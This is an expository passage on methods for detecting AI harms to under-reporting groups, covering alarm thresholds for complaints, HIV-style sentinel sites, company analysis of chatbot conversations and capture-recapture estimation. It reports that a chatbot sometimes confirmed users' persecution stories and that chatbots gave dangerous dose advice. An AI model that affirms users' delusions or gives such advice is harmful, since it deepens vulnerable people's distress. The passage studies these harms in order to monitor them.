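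A simpler version of the model, which assumed that every district was equally likely to report a flood, predicted later reports just as well as the full model. But using it would have sent fewer inspectors to poorer and less white areas. Predicting reports is a weak test of whether a model has found unreported floods, because a district that never reports provides no reports to confirm the model's predictions. Simulations in which the researchers knew the truth provide better evidence. In these, the full model scored 0.64 and the simpler one 0.52, hardly better than guessing. But the researchers generated the simulated data according to the full model's assumptions.

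Even when no two private harms are identical, one person's complaint can help identify similar harms to others whose cases went through the same automated rule in the same week. When some Robodebt recipients showed that income averaging had produced a false debt, the government had good reason to suspect the debts of others with irregular earnings, including those who had not complained. This approach is less promising for chatbots because what goes wrong depends heavily on what the user has said, and few conversations are closely comparable.

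### Setting an alarm threshold

Whoever runs such a test has to decide how much evidence is enough. The thresholds in AI law are poorly suited to this because they apply to one incident at a time. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together. The paper gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexual deepfakes an hour. Each picture might rank as moderately severe, but together they were among the worst cases. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to add together computer failures that have the same cause.

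The analyst can change β or α in the betting test. The table shows roughly how many complaints the test would need in the earlier example, where one of the 29 groups has 10% of the population and sends 40% of the complaints.

| | α = 1% | α = 10% | α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1.5 | 54 | 38 | 27 |
| β = 2 | 79 | 56 | 40 |
| β = 3 | 353 | 251 | 180 |

Accepting a 50% chance of a false alarm instead of 1% only halves the wait. Reducing β from 3 to 1.5 cuts it by a factor of more than six, but the alarm may then sound for a group that merely complains more than others.

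The costs of these errors fall on different people. After a false alarm, investigators waste their time, a company has to defend a sound product, and users may temporarily lose a service they value. A late alarm costs the people who suffer harm in the meantime. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *L* is the cost of waiting when the harm is real, it is worth investigating once the probability of real harm exceeds

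*F* / (*F* + *L*)

Suppose an unnecessary investigation would cost a welfare agency $20,000, and delaying a necessary one would cost wrongly refused claimants $180,000. The agency should investigate once the probability of harm reaches 10%. But if it counts only its own losses from delay, say $5,000 in extra appeals, it will wait until the probability is 80%. The problem is worse when claimants are too frightened to appeal, because the agency then loses less from delay while the claimants lose just as much. An agency or company that sets its own threshold will therefore tend to set it too high, even if it acts in good faith.

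The probability in this formula differs from α, which only limits how often the alarm sounds when no group's report share exceeds β times its population share. To estimate the probability of harm after an alarm, an analyst also needs to judge how common such harms are and whether the flagged group simply reports more than others.

Using several thresholds for different actions reduces the conflict. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* shows that an analyst can validly rerun the test on the same complaints with a higher β, and recommends starting low. A charity could read a group's complaints closely once the test flagged the group at a β of 1.2, ask the company for its decision records at 1.5, and call for the system's suspension at 2. The early steps should be private, because announcing that a program seems to harm people with HIV could expose those who complained. Some complaints,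 such as a report that a chatbot told someone how to take a fatal dose, need immediate action even if the stake has not reached $290.

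## Sentinel sites that ask everyone in a few chosen places

Statistical tests on complaints can't detect harm to a group that sends none. Sentinel sites don't rely on complaints. Staff at a chosen place, such as a clinic, ask or test everyone who attends, in the same way over time. Health agencies have tracked HIV like this since the late 1980s, so there is good evidence about what sentinel sites detect, what errors they produce and how they can harm the people being monitored.

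### How a sentinel site works

In 1988, epidemiologists recommended monitoring HIV through ordinary health services, including antenatal clinics. *HIV Surveillance Among Pregnant Women Attending Antenatal Clinics* (Dee, Garcia Calleja and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. Clinics already took blood from pregnant women to test for syphilis. Staff removed the names from the leftover blood so that nobody could trace a sample to a woman, then tested it for HIV, a practice that became known as unlinked anonymous testing.

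Organisers first choose sites that the people of interest visit for some ordinary reason and where staff can collect reliable data. *Epidemiological and performance indicators for occupational health services*, a Belgian study of workplace doctors, recommends choosing motivated professionals by location, sector, specialty and ability to diagnose accurately. Many early HIV sites were in places where doctors already knew of cases, which made it easier to find more cases but harder to draw conclusions about the whole country.

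Next, sentinel sites need a fixed case definition. For HIV this is a positive blood test, but for AI harm somebody has to write one. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. A legal aid office might ask, "Among clients who applied for housing benefit, how many had a valid claim refused this quarter?" If the office later starts counting delayed claims too, its figures will rise even if nothing has changed for claimants.

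Staff at a sentinel site ask everyone, including people who seem unaffected. In 2005, midwives at three hospitals in northern Uganda interviewed 3,976 (96.2%) of 4,135 consecutive women who came to the antenatal clinics, according to *HIV-1 prevalence and factors associated with infection in the conflict-affected region*. If staff had chosen whom to ask, their beliefs about who was at risk would have shaped the results. Asking everyone also protects people, because being asked reveals nothing about them.

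Sentinel sites can calculate a rate because they record how many people they asked, a denominator that complaint records lack. Three cases among 600 people, for example, is a rate of 0.5%. The site has to count people rather than visits, or a client who comes in every week will distort the figure.

Finally, the site repeats the process. *Decline in HIV Prevalence among Young Women in Zambia* followed 22 clinics through five rounds between 1994 and 2008. Among women aged 15 to 24, the median HIV rate fell from 27.4% to 15.5% at urban clinics and from 11.4% to 6.4% at rural ones. Only four rural clinics had a statistically significant decline, so the national trend hid large local differences. A clinic can still show a trend correctly when its patients differ from the wider population, as long as they differ in the same way every year.

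### Drug trends and workplace diseases

The US National Drug Early Warning System (NDEWS) uses the term "sentinel site" more loosely, and does not interview everyone who attends a particular place. Its *Sentinel Site Directors Report, January 2026* describes 16 sites, each a whole city or state. Each site's director collects local figures on drug use, illness and death, and answers new questions every month.

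The directors' figures have different denominators, which affects what they can show. NDEWS's *Weekly Briefing Issue 280* reports that cocaine turned up in a preliminary 33% of drug-positive drivers in Houston in 2025, compared with 18% to 26% in earlier years. Cocaine use may have risen, but the share could also have grown because fewer drivers used other drugs. A site can also usefully report that a problem has not arrived. In NDEWS's *Sentinel Site Director Report* (2026), the San Francisco director wrote that xylazine and nitazenes, two contaminants that have caused alarm elsewhere, remained uncommon there.

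Monthly questions suit AI because products change faster than a yearly survey can follow. But a site that keeps changing its questions can't measure a trend. A sensible compromise would be to keep a short set of core questions fixed and vary one or two others.

Another approach is to choose events instead of places. *Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)* (Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues, 1984; first published in 1983) built on an earlier list of preventable illnesses and deaths that should each prompt the question "Why did this happen?" A single case of polio, for example, means that vaccination has failed somewhere. An event qualified for the earlier list if doctors could recognise it fairly easily, prevention or treatment could have averted it, and one case justified a search for causes.

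Rutstein and colleagues applied the idea to a list of 50 work-related conditions because doctors were missing these diseases. Only six of 67 physicians on a lung pathology course identified asbestosis on a straightforward slide, although 75% to 80% of diagnoses were correct for diseases unrelated to work.

Some conditions on the list, such as coal miners' lung disease, hardly ever occur without exposure at work. Others, such as lung cancer, usually have another cause, so an investigator also needs to know the patient's job. At the time, only 12 of the 50 US states routinely coded occupation from death certificates. Rutstein and colleagues also warned that cancer may appear so long after exposure that the workplace has completely changed.

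A list for AI could include the arrest of someone who was demonstrably elsewhere, a benefit debt that the claimant's payslips disprove, and a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. A lawyer or doctor who saw one case could report it without waiting for a pattern. This would shorten the delay that worried Rutstein and colleagues, but the software could still have changed before anyone investigated.

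### How well clinics represented everyone else

From about 2000, many countries also tested people for HIV in household surveys, which made it possible to check the clinics' figures. *Comparison of adult HIV prevalence from national population-based surveys and antenatal clinic* (Gouws, Mishra and Fowler, 2008) compared the two in 26 countries. The gap varied widely, but the household figure was typically about 20% lower than the clinic figure, so the paper recommended multiplying clinic estimates by 0.8 in countries without a survey.

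| Country, area and survey year | Household survey | Clinic estimate | Survey ÷ clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi, urban, 2004 | 18.3% | 18.4% | 0.99 |
| Zambia, rural, 2002 | 10.8% | 12.7% | 0.85 |
| Ethiopia, urban, 2005 | 5.6% | 10.5% | 0.53 |
| Central African Republic, rural, 2006 | 4.7% | 15.4% | 0.31 |
| Uganda, rural, 2004 | 5.7% | 4.3% | 1.33 |

Multiplying by 0.8 would reduce the rural estimate for the Central African Republic to 12.3%, still more than twice the survey's figure. In rural Uganda, it would lower an estimate that was already too low.

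National studies found closer agreement between clinic and household survey estimates in some places. In Zimbabwe, *Comparison of HIV Prevalence Estimates for Zimbabwe from Antenatal Clinic Surveillance (2006)* (Gonese, Dzangare and colleagues, 2010) reported an HIV prevalence of 17.9% from clinics and 18.1% from a household survey. In Zambia, *Reducing uncertainties in global HIV prevalence estimates* (Dzekedzeke and Fylkesnes, 2006) reported 16.9% and 15.6%, respectively.

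Much of the error seems to come from where the clinics were. Montana, Mishra and Hong (2008) examined five African countries in *Comparison of HIV prevalence estimates from antenatal care surveillance and population-based surveys*. In four of them, the national survey gave a lower estimate of HIV prevalence than the clinics did. When the researchers counted only survey respondents who lived within 15 kilometres of a clinic, the estimates were similar.

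Testing only pregnant women can also make HIV look more or less common than it is. *Association between fertility and HIV status* points out that women who abstain from sex or use condoms are less likely to be pregnant and less likely to have HIV, so clinics miss many uninfected women. But HIV may also reduce fertility, in which case clinics miss infected women.

A legal aid office would give a much more biased estimate of AI harm than antenatal clinics give of HIV. Women go to antenatal clinics because they are pregnant, whether or not they have HIV, but people go to a lawyer because something has gone wrong. Suppose an AI system has harmed 250 people in a group of 50,000, and half of those harmed visit the office, along with 5% of everyone else. Then 125 of the office's roughly 2,610 visitors will have been harmed, a rate of 4.8% when the true rate is 0.5%. The rate would be about right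 at a food bank that harmed and unharmed people were equally likely to visit.

The legal aid office is the better site for finding a new harm, though. Staff there would need to interview about 60 people from the group to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one case, compared with about 600 at the food bank. Places where people bring their problems are therefore better for early warning, while a harm rate is better estimated at places people visit for other reasons.

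### People who attend no site

Some people avoid every place that might ask them questions. Rennie, Turner and colleagues (2009), in *Conducting Unlinked Anonymous HIV Surveillance in Developing Countries*, describe health officials who needed about 300 blood samples from sex workers at public clinics, which few of them attended. They also cite a review that judged only 47 of 167 national HIV surveillance systems adequate in their timing, consistency, coverage and choice of groups. Household surveys don't fill this gap, because they leave out people living in brothels, prisons and hostels. Gouws and colleagues report that this omission barely affects national estimates. But it matters a great deal for studies of sex workers or prisoners.

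Respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced in 1997, reaches members of stigmatized groups through their acquaintances. Researchers start with a few members of the group and give each about three numbered coupons to pass on to other members. Anyone who brings a coupon can take part and receives coupons to pass on. Participants earn money for the interview and for each person they recruit. Researchers have used the method widely to study HIV among sex workers and people who inject drugs.

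People with many acquaintances are more likely to receive a coupon, so the analyst gives them less weight. If *d* is the number of group members a participant knows, then

estimated harm rate = (sum of 1/*d* over harmed participants) / (sum of 1/*d* over all participants)

Suppose 50 participants each know 20 members, and two of these participants have suffered harm. Another 50 participants each know only five members, and six of these participants have suffered harm. The unadjusted rate is 8%. Weighting each participant by the inverse of the number of members they know raises the rate to (2/20 + 6/5) / (50/20 + 50/5), or 10.4%, because the sample contains too few of the isolated people, who suffer more harm.

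This correction works only if acquaintance is mutual and people report *d* accurately and hand out coupons more or less at random. Coupon recruitment also can't reach somebody who knows no other member, such as, perhaps, a gay teenager who has told nobody. Friends tend to resemble each other, so 100 people recruited this way give less information than 100 chosen at random. The coupon numbers are also risky because they record who knows whom in a group that may be hiding from the police.

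### The chance of finding a case

In the opening section's example, group B had 50,000 members, 0.5% of whom suffered harm, and only 0.5% of those harmed made a report. If a site asks *n* members, a share *p* have suffered harm, and a share *q* of those are willing to say so, then

chance of finding at least one case = 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

If 0.5% of a group has been harmed and everyone harmed discloses it when asked, the chance of finding at least one case among 600 people is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%. The formula assumes that the people asked resemble a random sample of the group.

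| Channel | Members covered | Share of harmed people who speak up | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel site | 600 | 100% | 3 | 95% |
| Sentinel site | 600 | 50% | 1.5 | 78% |
| Sentinel site | 600 | 10% | 0.3 | 26% |
| Passive reporting | 50,000 | 0.5% | 1.25 | 71% |

If half of the harmed people disclose when asked, asking 600 members gives slightly better odds of detecting the harm than waiting for reports from all 50,000. At five minutes each, the interviews would take 50 hours.

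The sentinel site's advantage disappears if the passive reporting rate is higher. The expected number of cases is the same for both channels when 600 × *q* equals 50,000 multiplied by the reporting rate. With *q* at 50%, that happens at a reporting rate of 0.6%. If group B reported as readily as group A, at 5%, the expected number of passive reports would be 12.5, and at least one would almost certainly arrive. A sentinel site is worth its cost only when the group rarely reports or when somebody needs a denominator to calculate how common the harm is.

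Finding no cases is informative when we know how many people were asked. If 600 people would freely disclose harm and none reports any, the true rate is probably below 0.5%, because a rate that high would produce at least one case 95% of the time. If only half would disclose harm, the limit is 1%. By contrast, a lack of reports through the passive channel would be little evidence of whether members of group B had suffered harm.

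Sentinel sites are likely to miss rare harms. If an AI system harms one person in 10,000, a site that interviews 600 people has a 6% chance of finding a case, and it would need about 30,000 interviews for a 95% chance. Small numbers also make trends hard to see. A site that averages three cases a year will find six or more in about 8% of years by chance alone, so a single doubling is weak evidence that harm is increasing.

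The spread of the interviews also matters. Suppose ten cities have equal shares of group B, and only one uses the faulty system, which harms 5% of the members there. The overall rate is still 0.5%. If all 600 interviews take place in one city chosen at random, the chance of finding a case is about 10%, because that city probably doesn't use the system. With 60 interviews in each city, the chance is about 95%. Software that a county or landlord buys locally therefore calls for many small sites, whereas a chatbot that everyone uses could be monitored from a few.

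### Sites for AI harm

Legal aid offices, shelters, helplines, harm-reduction services (such as needle exchanges) and migrant centres already talk to people who would not complain to a regulator. The table gives invented, untested questions that these places could add to their intake forms.

| Site | Question about the event | Follow-up about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Legal aid office | In the past three months, has an agency stopped, cut or demanded back a payment that you thought was right? | Did the letter give a reason or mention an automated check? May we see it? |
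| Shelter | Has anyone shared, or threatened to share, a sexual picture of you that was fake? | Do you know how they made it or where it appeared? |
| Harm-reduction service | Has advice about a dose or a mixture ever made you ill? | Did it come from a person, a website or a chatbot? |
| Migrant centre | Has a wrong translation caused you to miss a date or take the wrong medicine? | Who or what translated it? |
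| Mental health helpline | Has anything you talk to online left you more frightened or more alone? | If it was a chatbot, which one, how often and what for? |

The first question in each row doesn't mention AI because many people don't know that software was involved, and because mentioning it might encourage them to blame it. The helpline's follow-up question resembles the advice in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, that clinicians ask which models a patient uses, why, how often, and with what effect on work and relationships. A helpline can't question someone during a crisis, so it would have to wait for a follow-up call and record how many callers it never asked.

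Every site should also ask whether the person told anyone else about the event. The answers give a reporting rate for the people who attend and would help researchers compare the site's records with other lists later.

The staff then have to separate AI harm from other harm, and Rutstein and colleagues' division of diseases is a useful model. A fake nude or a dangerous answer from a chatbot involves AI by its nature, so the staff need only confirm that it happened. A refused benefit claim or a closed bank account usually has another cause. For these, the staff would record the event first, then look for evidence of software in letters, screenshots or the agency's own records. A reviewer who doesn't know the client could grade the link to AI as confirmed, probable, unknown or ruled out. Many cases will be unknown, and counting them as ruled out would hide harms that victims cannot trace.

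Even a confirmed link to software doesn't prove that the software caused the harm, because officials make mistakes too. Comparing error rates with and without software can help. Suppose software assessed 400 clients' claims, and 40 of these claims (10%) were wrongly refused. Officials assessed another 200 claims without software and wrongly refused 12 (6%). At the officials' rate, the 400 clients would have had 24 wrongful refusals, so software may account for the other 16. The comparison can't show which 16 those were. The two sets of claims may also differ in difficulty, and with numbers this small the gap could be due to chance.

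As of December 2026, no published project seems to ask everyone at fixed sites about AI harm. A 2025 article in Psychiatric Times reported no known systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots. TechTonic Justice, as described in its report *Inescapable AI*, is an American organisation that supports legal aid programmes and their clients against harms from AI, so it would be well placed to host a network of sites. Common Dreams quotes its estimate that AI helps decide some key aspect of life for 92 million low-income Americans, though this measures exposure rather than harm. Practice Source's *A poverty lawyer’s guide to fighting automated decision-making harms on low-income communities* sorts automated decisions into consumer law, family law, housing, public benefits, education and work, with a further section on the surveillance of immigrants. A legal aid office could use the same headings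 for its questions.

The nearest thing to a sentinel study comes from Denmark, where, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. The notes were written between September 2022 and June 2025, and the search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for 38 of these patients, most commonly involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

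The study covered a known number of patients in a defined place and period, but the clinics did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. A case could appear only if the patient or a relative mentioned a chatbot and somebody wrote it down. The 38 patients, about 0.07% of the total, are therefore a minimum for suspected harm. Mentions increased over time, partly because staff became more aware of the problem, so we can't tell from the notes whether harm increased. Aarhus University advises clinicians to ask their patients about chatbots. If every clinic in the region asked every new patient one question about them, the clinics would form a true sentinel system with little extra work.

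OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) records the whole study, including all 38 patients, as a single item in its news-based incident monitor. The summary gives the figure of 54,000 patients, which a hasty reader could mistake for the number harmed.

### What AI companies can see for themselves

A company that runs a chatbot can examine conversations without surveying anyone. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each. The system then discards clusters with too few conversations or users, and another model removes any description that still reveals private information.

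Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49, and no network of clinics could cover so many people so cheaply. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were already known, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution.

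Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to the average one, so passive reporting would probably miss much of this harm. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning also include people who may never have complained.

Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, and they mostly measured the potential for harm. They found some users who later regretted sending messages that Claude had written, but they usually couldn't learn what happened after a conversation ended, which a clinic or shelter can ask about.

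Companies also can't see people who don't use their product, such as women in sexual deepfakes or people whose benefit claims are assessed by software. Most users who are undocumented or sell sex never tell the company, so it can rarely compare harm rates between groups. Guessing these traits from what users type would be error-prone and could endanger them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) adds that when people run openly released models on their own computers, there may be no company that can collect the data.

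The privacy rules that protect small groups also make them harder to detect. If the smallest permitted cluster is 50 conversations, a problem that occurs in 40 out of a million will disappear or merge into a broader cluster. Anthropic lifts this limit when it uses Clio to look for abuse, and a few authorised staff can then trace results to individual accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that an attacker can extract private information from cluster summaries even with the limits in place. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate totals could also expose something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it.

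*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that companies may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, and that finding these harms depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Sentinel sites would reduce that dependence because staff would also ask people who do not intend to report. Stein and colleagues recommend linking companies' usage data with evidence of impact, including surveys of affected people. For example, a company could report how many conversations about drug doses took place in a city, and a needle exchange there could report how many of its clients had fallen ill after such a conversation. Stein and colleagues warn that governments that rely on voluntary cooperation will hear most from the companies most willing to talk. They point out that Britain's statistics office can already require businesses to provide data.

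### When monitoring harms the people monitored

Unlinked anonymous testing seemed harmless at first. *Routine feedback of test results to participants in clinic- and survey-based surveillance* reports that in the early years there was no treatment, so learning that she had HIV seemed to offer a woman few advantages and might lead her family to reject her. Defenders of the testing also argued that asking for consent would make the results less accurate, since women who feared they had HIV might refuse. Rennie and colleagues report that American health officials, lawyers and civil liberties activists saw no ethical problem with it in 1988.

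That changed by the mid-1990s, when drugs could reduce the chance that a mother would infect her baby. The programme was detecting infections in women's blood but had made it impossible to tell the women. Critics compared this to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, and in 1995 the United States stopped the testing in antenatal clinics. Britain continued, and Rennie and colleagues cite a record of 5 million tests there without a breach of confidentiality. Some countries could evidently keep the results secret, but the harder objection was that secrecy prevented anyone from helping the infected women.

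Secrecy also failed at other sites. Rennie and colleagues describe one where midwives learned that a sex worker had tested positive and gave her name to an organisation they thought could help her. Officials who needed 300 samples pressed a sex workers' organisation into drawing blood without consent. In Bangladesh, breaches of confidentiality after unofficial HIV tests led to sex workers being jailed. When officials there published surveillance results, police and welfare agencies evicted women from the brothels surveyed. Removing names would not have prevented the evictions, because the results identified the brothels.

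A newer dispute concerns molecular HIV surveillance. Doctors routinely sequence the virus's genes to choose a patient's drugs, and laboratories pass these sequences to health departments. Clusters of very similar sequences suggest that the virus is spreading quickly among a group of people. In 2018, CDC required the health departments it funds to look for these clusters. *Prioritization of ethical concerns regarding HIV molecular epidemiology by public health practitioners* reports that CDC credits the method with helping to find hundreds of growing clusters. Critics have called for a moratorium on the practice.

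Patients gave blood for treatment, and nobody asked them about this second use. *Health policy counterpublics* describes how networks of people with HIV organised against it, fearing that police could use the data in places where failing to disclose HIV is a crime. *What Should Health Departments Do with HIV Sequence Data?* warns of a particular danger to undocumented people, but adds that the older practice of reporting patients by name carries similar risks. *More evidence is needed to improve molecular HIV surveillance for cluster detection* argues that the case for the method is still incomplete.

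In *Consent in the practice of molecular HIV epidemiology*, researchers interviewed 41 people in North Carolina, including people with HIV, and 82.5% supported the practice without individual consent. Some worried that asking for consent would deter people from getting tested. Many supporters still wanted the public to know more about the practice. The sample was small, came from one state, and included people who worked in HIV services.

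AI monitoring could repeat both disputes. Searching clinical notes for the word "chatbot" reuses records written for another purpose, as the HIV programmes reused blood. A company that scans conversations for signs of crisis knows which accounts they came from, so it could offer help, which a laboratory with unlabelled blood could not. If the company offers none, it is open to the objection that ended the American programme. People who learn that a legal aid office or a chatbot passes on what they say may also stop confiding in either.

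Health agencies responded to the first dispute by changing the system. Dee and colleagues explain that the World Health Organization now prefers countries to use the results of ordinary HIV tests, which women can decline. Women who accept the test learn their result, and clinics refer those who need treatment. For the remaining sites, Rennie and colleagues propose site-specific written procedures, independent monitoring boards, and consultation with sex workers' organisations before anyone collects or publishes data. They also object to questions with no clear medical purpose, such as asking pregnant women about sex with foreigners.

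An AI sentinel site could adopt most of this. Staff would explain the questions, accept refusals, and help anyone who reported a harm, for example by appealing a benefit decision. The form would not ask about immigration status or sex work, because it is usually enough to know that a client came to a migrant centre. The organisation that serves the group would hold the records and could veto any publication that named a place small enough to raid.

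Asking for consent weakens early warning less than supporters of unlinked testing feared. If half of the harmed people in group B refused to take part and everyone else agreed, a site that invited 600 members would still have about a 78% chance of finding a case. Its estimate of the harm rate would be about half the true figure, but that error matters less for deciding whether to investigate than for measuring the rate. Keeping reports secret from the authorities is harder to guarantee, because a court can order a charity to hand over its files. The safest site would therefore keep only a running count of events and no record of who reported them.

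## Capture-recapture estimates of harms missing from every list

A sentinel site counts harm among the people who come to it. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between several incomplete lists to estimate how many harmed people appear on none of them. Biologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking and releasing some fish, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Researchers who apply the method to lists of people often call it multiple systems estimation.

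*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces capture-recapture to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661. In the 1820s the statistician Adolphe Quetelet promoted the method as a cheaper way to take a census, then gave it up when a critic questioned its assumptions.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Suppose a helpline and a legal clinic each list people whom an AI system has harmed. The helpline has *n*₁ people on its list, the clinic has *n*₂, and *m* people are on both. If the clinic's clients are neither more nor less likely than other harmed people to have called the helpline, the share of them who called should match the share of all *N* harmed people who called:

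*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*

Rearranging this gives the two-list estimate:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

A large overlap suggests that the lists have found most of the people, and a small one suggests that many are still missing.

In the opening section's example, an AI system harmed 250 members of group B. Suppose only 100 of them would ever seek help. The helpline lists 40, the clinic lists 30, and 12 are on both, so the capture-recapture estimate is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 people. Together the lists contain 58 different people, so 42 help-seekers are on neither.

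The estimate is correct for people who would seek help, but it leaves out the 150 who contact nobody. They had no chance of appearing on either list, so they do not affect the overlap, and an analyst could not tell from the data that they exist. The method's most serious limitation for stigmatized groups is that it can estimate how many people the lists missed by chance, but not how many hide from every organisation that keeps a list.

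The simple formula also tends to overestimate when the lists are short, and it fails completely when nobody is on both, because it then divides by zero. Chapman's correction largely removes this problem:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For group B this gives 41 × 31 / 13 − 1, or about 97. The 95% range, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 65 to 129.

With shorter lists, the estimate is close to useless. If the helpline had listed 10 people and the clinic 8, Chapman's formula would estimate a total of 98 people with nobody on both lists, about 49 with one person on both, and 32 with two. Capture-recapture is therefore better for measuring a known harm than for giving the first warning of a new one.

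### How the assumptions fail

The two-list estimate assumes that the population is closed (nobody joins or leaves it between the lists), people are matched exactly across lists, the lists are independent, and everyone has the same chance of appearing on a given list. The table shows what happens when each assumption fails. In every row, 100 people are seeking help at any one time, with 40 on the helpline's list and 30 on the clinic's.

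| What happens | People found on both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | 12 | 100 |
| A third of the people move away between the two lists and newcomers replace them | 8 | 150 |
| Staff miss three matches because callers gave false names | 9 | 133 |
| The helpline refers callers to the clinic | 20 | 60 |
| Half the people are confident and tend to use both services, while half are fearful and rarely use either | 18 | 67 |
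| Half the people trust mainly the helpline and half mainly the clinic | 6 | 200 |

Referrals create positive dependence, meaning that a person on one list is more likely to be on the other. This increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Negative dependence, which can arise when a clinic turns away people the helpline is already assisting, reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

Unequal chances of capture can make the estimate too high or too low. In the fifth row, confident people have a 70% chance of being on the helpline's list and a 50% chance of being on the clinic's, while fearful people have a 10% chance for each. Confident people dominate both lists, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. Binette and Steorts prove that if the chance of capture varies between people but each person has the same chance for both lists, the two-list estimate can never be too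 high in large samples. In one of their examples, the average chance of being on a given list is one in nine but varies widely between people, and the estimate is only five-ninths of the true total. Stigma probably produces this pattern often, because people afraid of exposure tend to avoid every service.

The usual remedy is to divide people into more similar groups and estimate each group separately. With the figures in the fifth row, the estimates for confident and fearful people would each be 50, and the total would be correct. But the analyst would have to know who was fearful. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in Gaza, allows for characteristics that some records leave blank. It assumes that among people who share the same other characteristics and appear on the same lists, whether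 an entry is blank doesn't depend on the missing information. That seems doubtful for immigration status or sex work, which people may leave blank because of what the answer would be.

An analyst who suspects dependence can at least show how much it matters. The number of people on neither list is

missing = θ × (helpline only × clinic only) / both

θ is an odds ratio, the odds of being on the clinic's list for people on the helpline's list divided by the same odds for people who aren't. The two-list estimate assumes that θ is 1. In the referral example, 20 people are on the helpline's list only, 10 are on the clinic's only and 20 are on both, so the estimate is that 10 people are missing from both lists. But θ is 5 in this example, so 50 people are missing. Someone who thought θ could be anywhere from 1 to 5 should report a total of 60 to 100 people, including the 50 already listed.

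### Three or more lists

A third list can show how strongly the first two are linked. Suppose a food bank asks all its visitors about harm, and half of the 100 help-seekers visit it, whether or not they have used the helpline or clinic.

| | At the food bank | Not at the food bank |
|---|---|---|
| On both the helpline's and clinic's lists | 10 | 10 |
| Helpline only | 10 | 10 |
| Clinic only | 5 | 5 |
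| Neither | 25 | unknown |

Among people at the food bank, the analyst knows all four counts and can calculate θ as (10 × 25) / (10 × 5) = 5. If θ is also 5 among people who did not go to the food bank, the number missing from all three lists is 5 × (10 × 5) / 10 = 25. The three lists contain 75 people, so the estimated total is 100, which is correct, while the estimate from the helpline and clinic alone was 60.

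Researchers usually do this with a log-linear model, which extends to any number of lists. For three lists it is

log(expected count) = *u* + *aH* + *bC* + *cF* + *dHC* + *eHF* + *fCF* + *gHCF*

*H*, *C* and *F* are 1 for people on the helpline's, clinic's and food bank's lists respectively, and 0 otherwise. The terms *a*, *b* and *c* reflect the length of each list, and *d*, *e* and *f* reflect the links between pairs of lists. The last term, *g*, is the three-way interaction, which allows the link between the helpline and clinic lists to differ between people who are on the food bank's list and people who aren't. For someone on no list, every term except *u* is zero, so the expected number of missing people is exp(*u*).

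The model has eight unknowns but only seven counts. Analysts therefore set *g* to zero, which assumes that θ is the same in both columns of the table. They can't test this assumption with the data, because the seven counts would be the same whatever θ was among people who avoid the food bank. If θ were 10 in that group, 50 people would be missing and the total would be 125, whereas if it were 2, 10 would be missing and the total would be 85. Adding lists doesn't solve the problem, because five lists provide 31 counts for 32 unknowns.

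Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show how much the estimate can depend on what is assumed about the relationship between lists. Four lists named 4,400 civilians killed in Kosovo between March and June 1999. The American Bar Association's list had 1,528 of them, Human Rights Watch's had 685, and 108 were on both. If those two lists are independent, the estimated total is 1,528 × 685 / 108, or 9,691. The original analysis instead assumed no four-way interaction among the lists. Under that assumption, the same data give an estimate of 16,941.

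Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the two organisations interviewed refugees in similar places and made no overt effort to include or exclude witnesses who had already spoken to someone else. This argument is about how people compiled the lists, which a reader can check. It is much harder to grasp what it means to set the highest interaction among four lists to zero, because that assumption makes certain ratios of odds ratios equal. They conclude that an analyst who can't justify any such assumption should not publish an estimate. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) develops a less drastic option, which is to let the highest interaction vary within a stated limit and report the resulting range of totals.

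### Modern slavery in the UK

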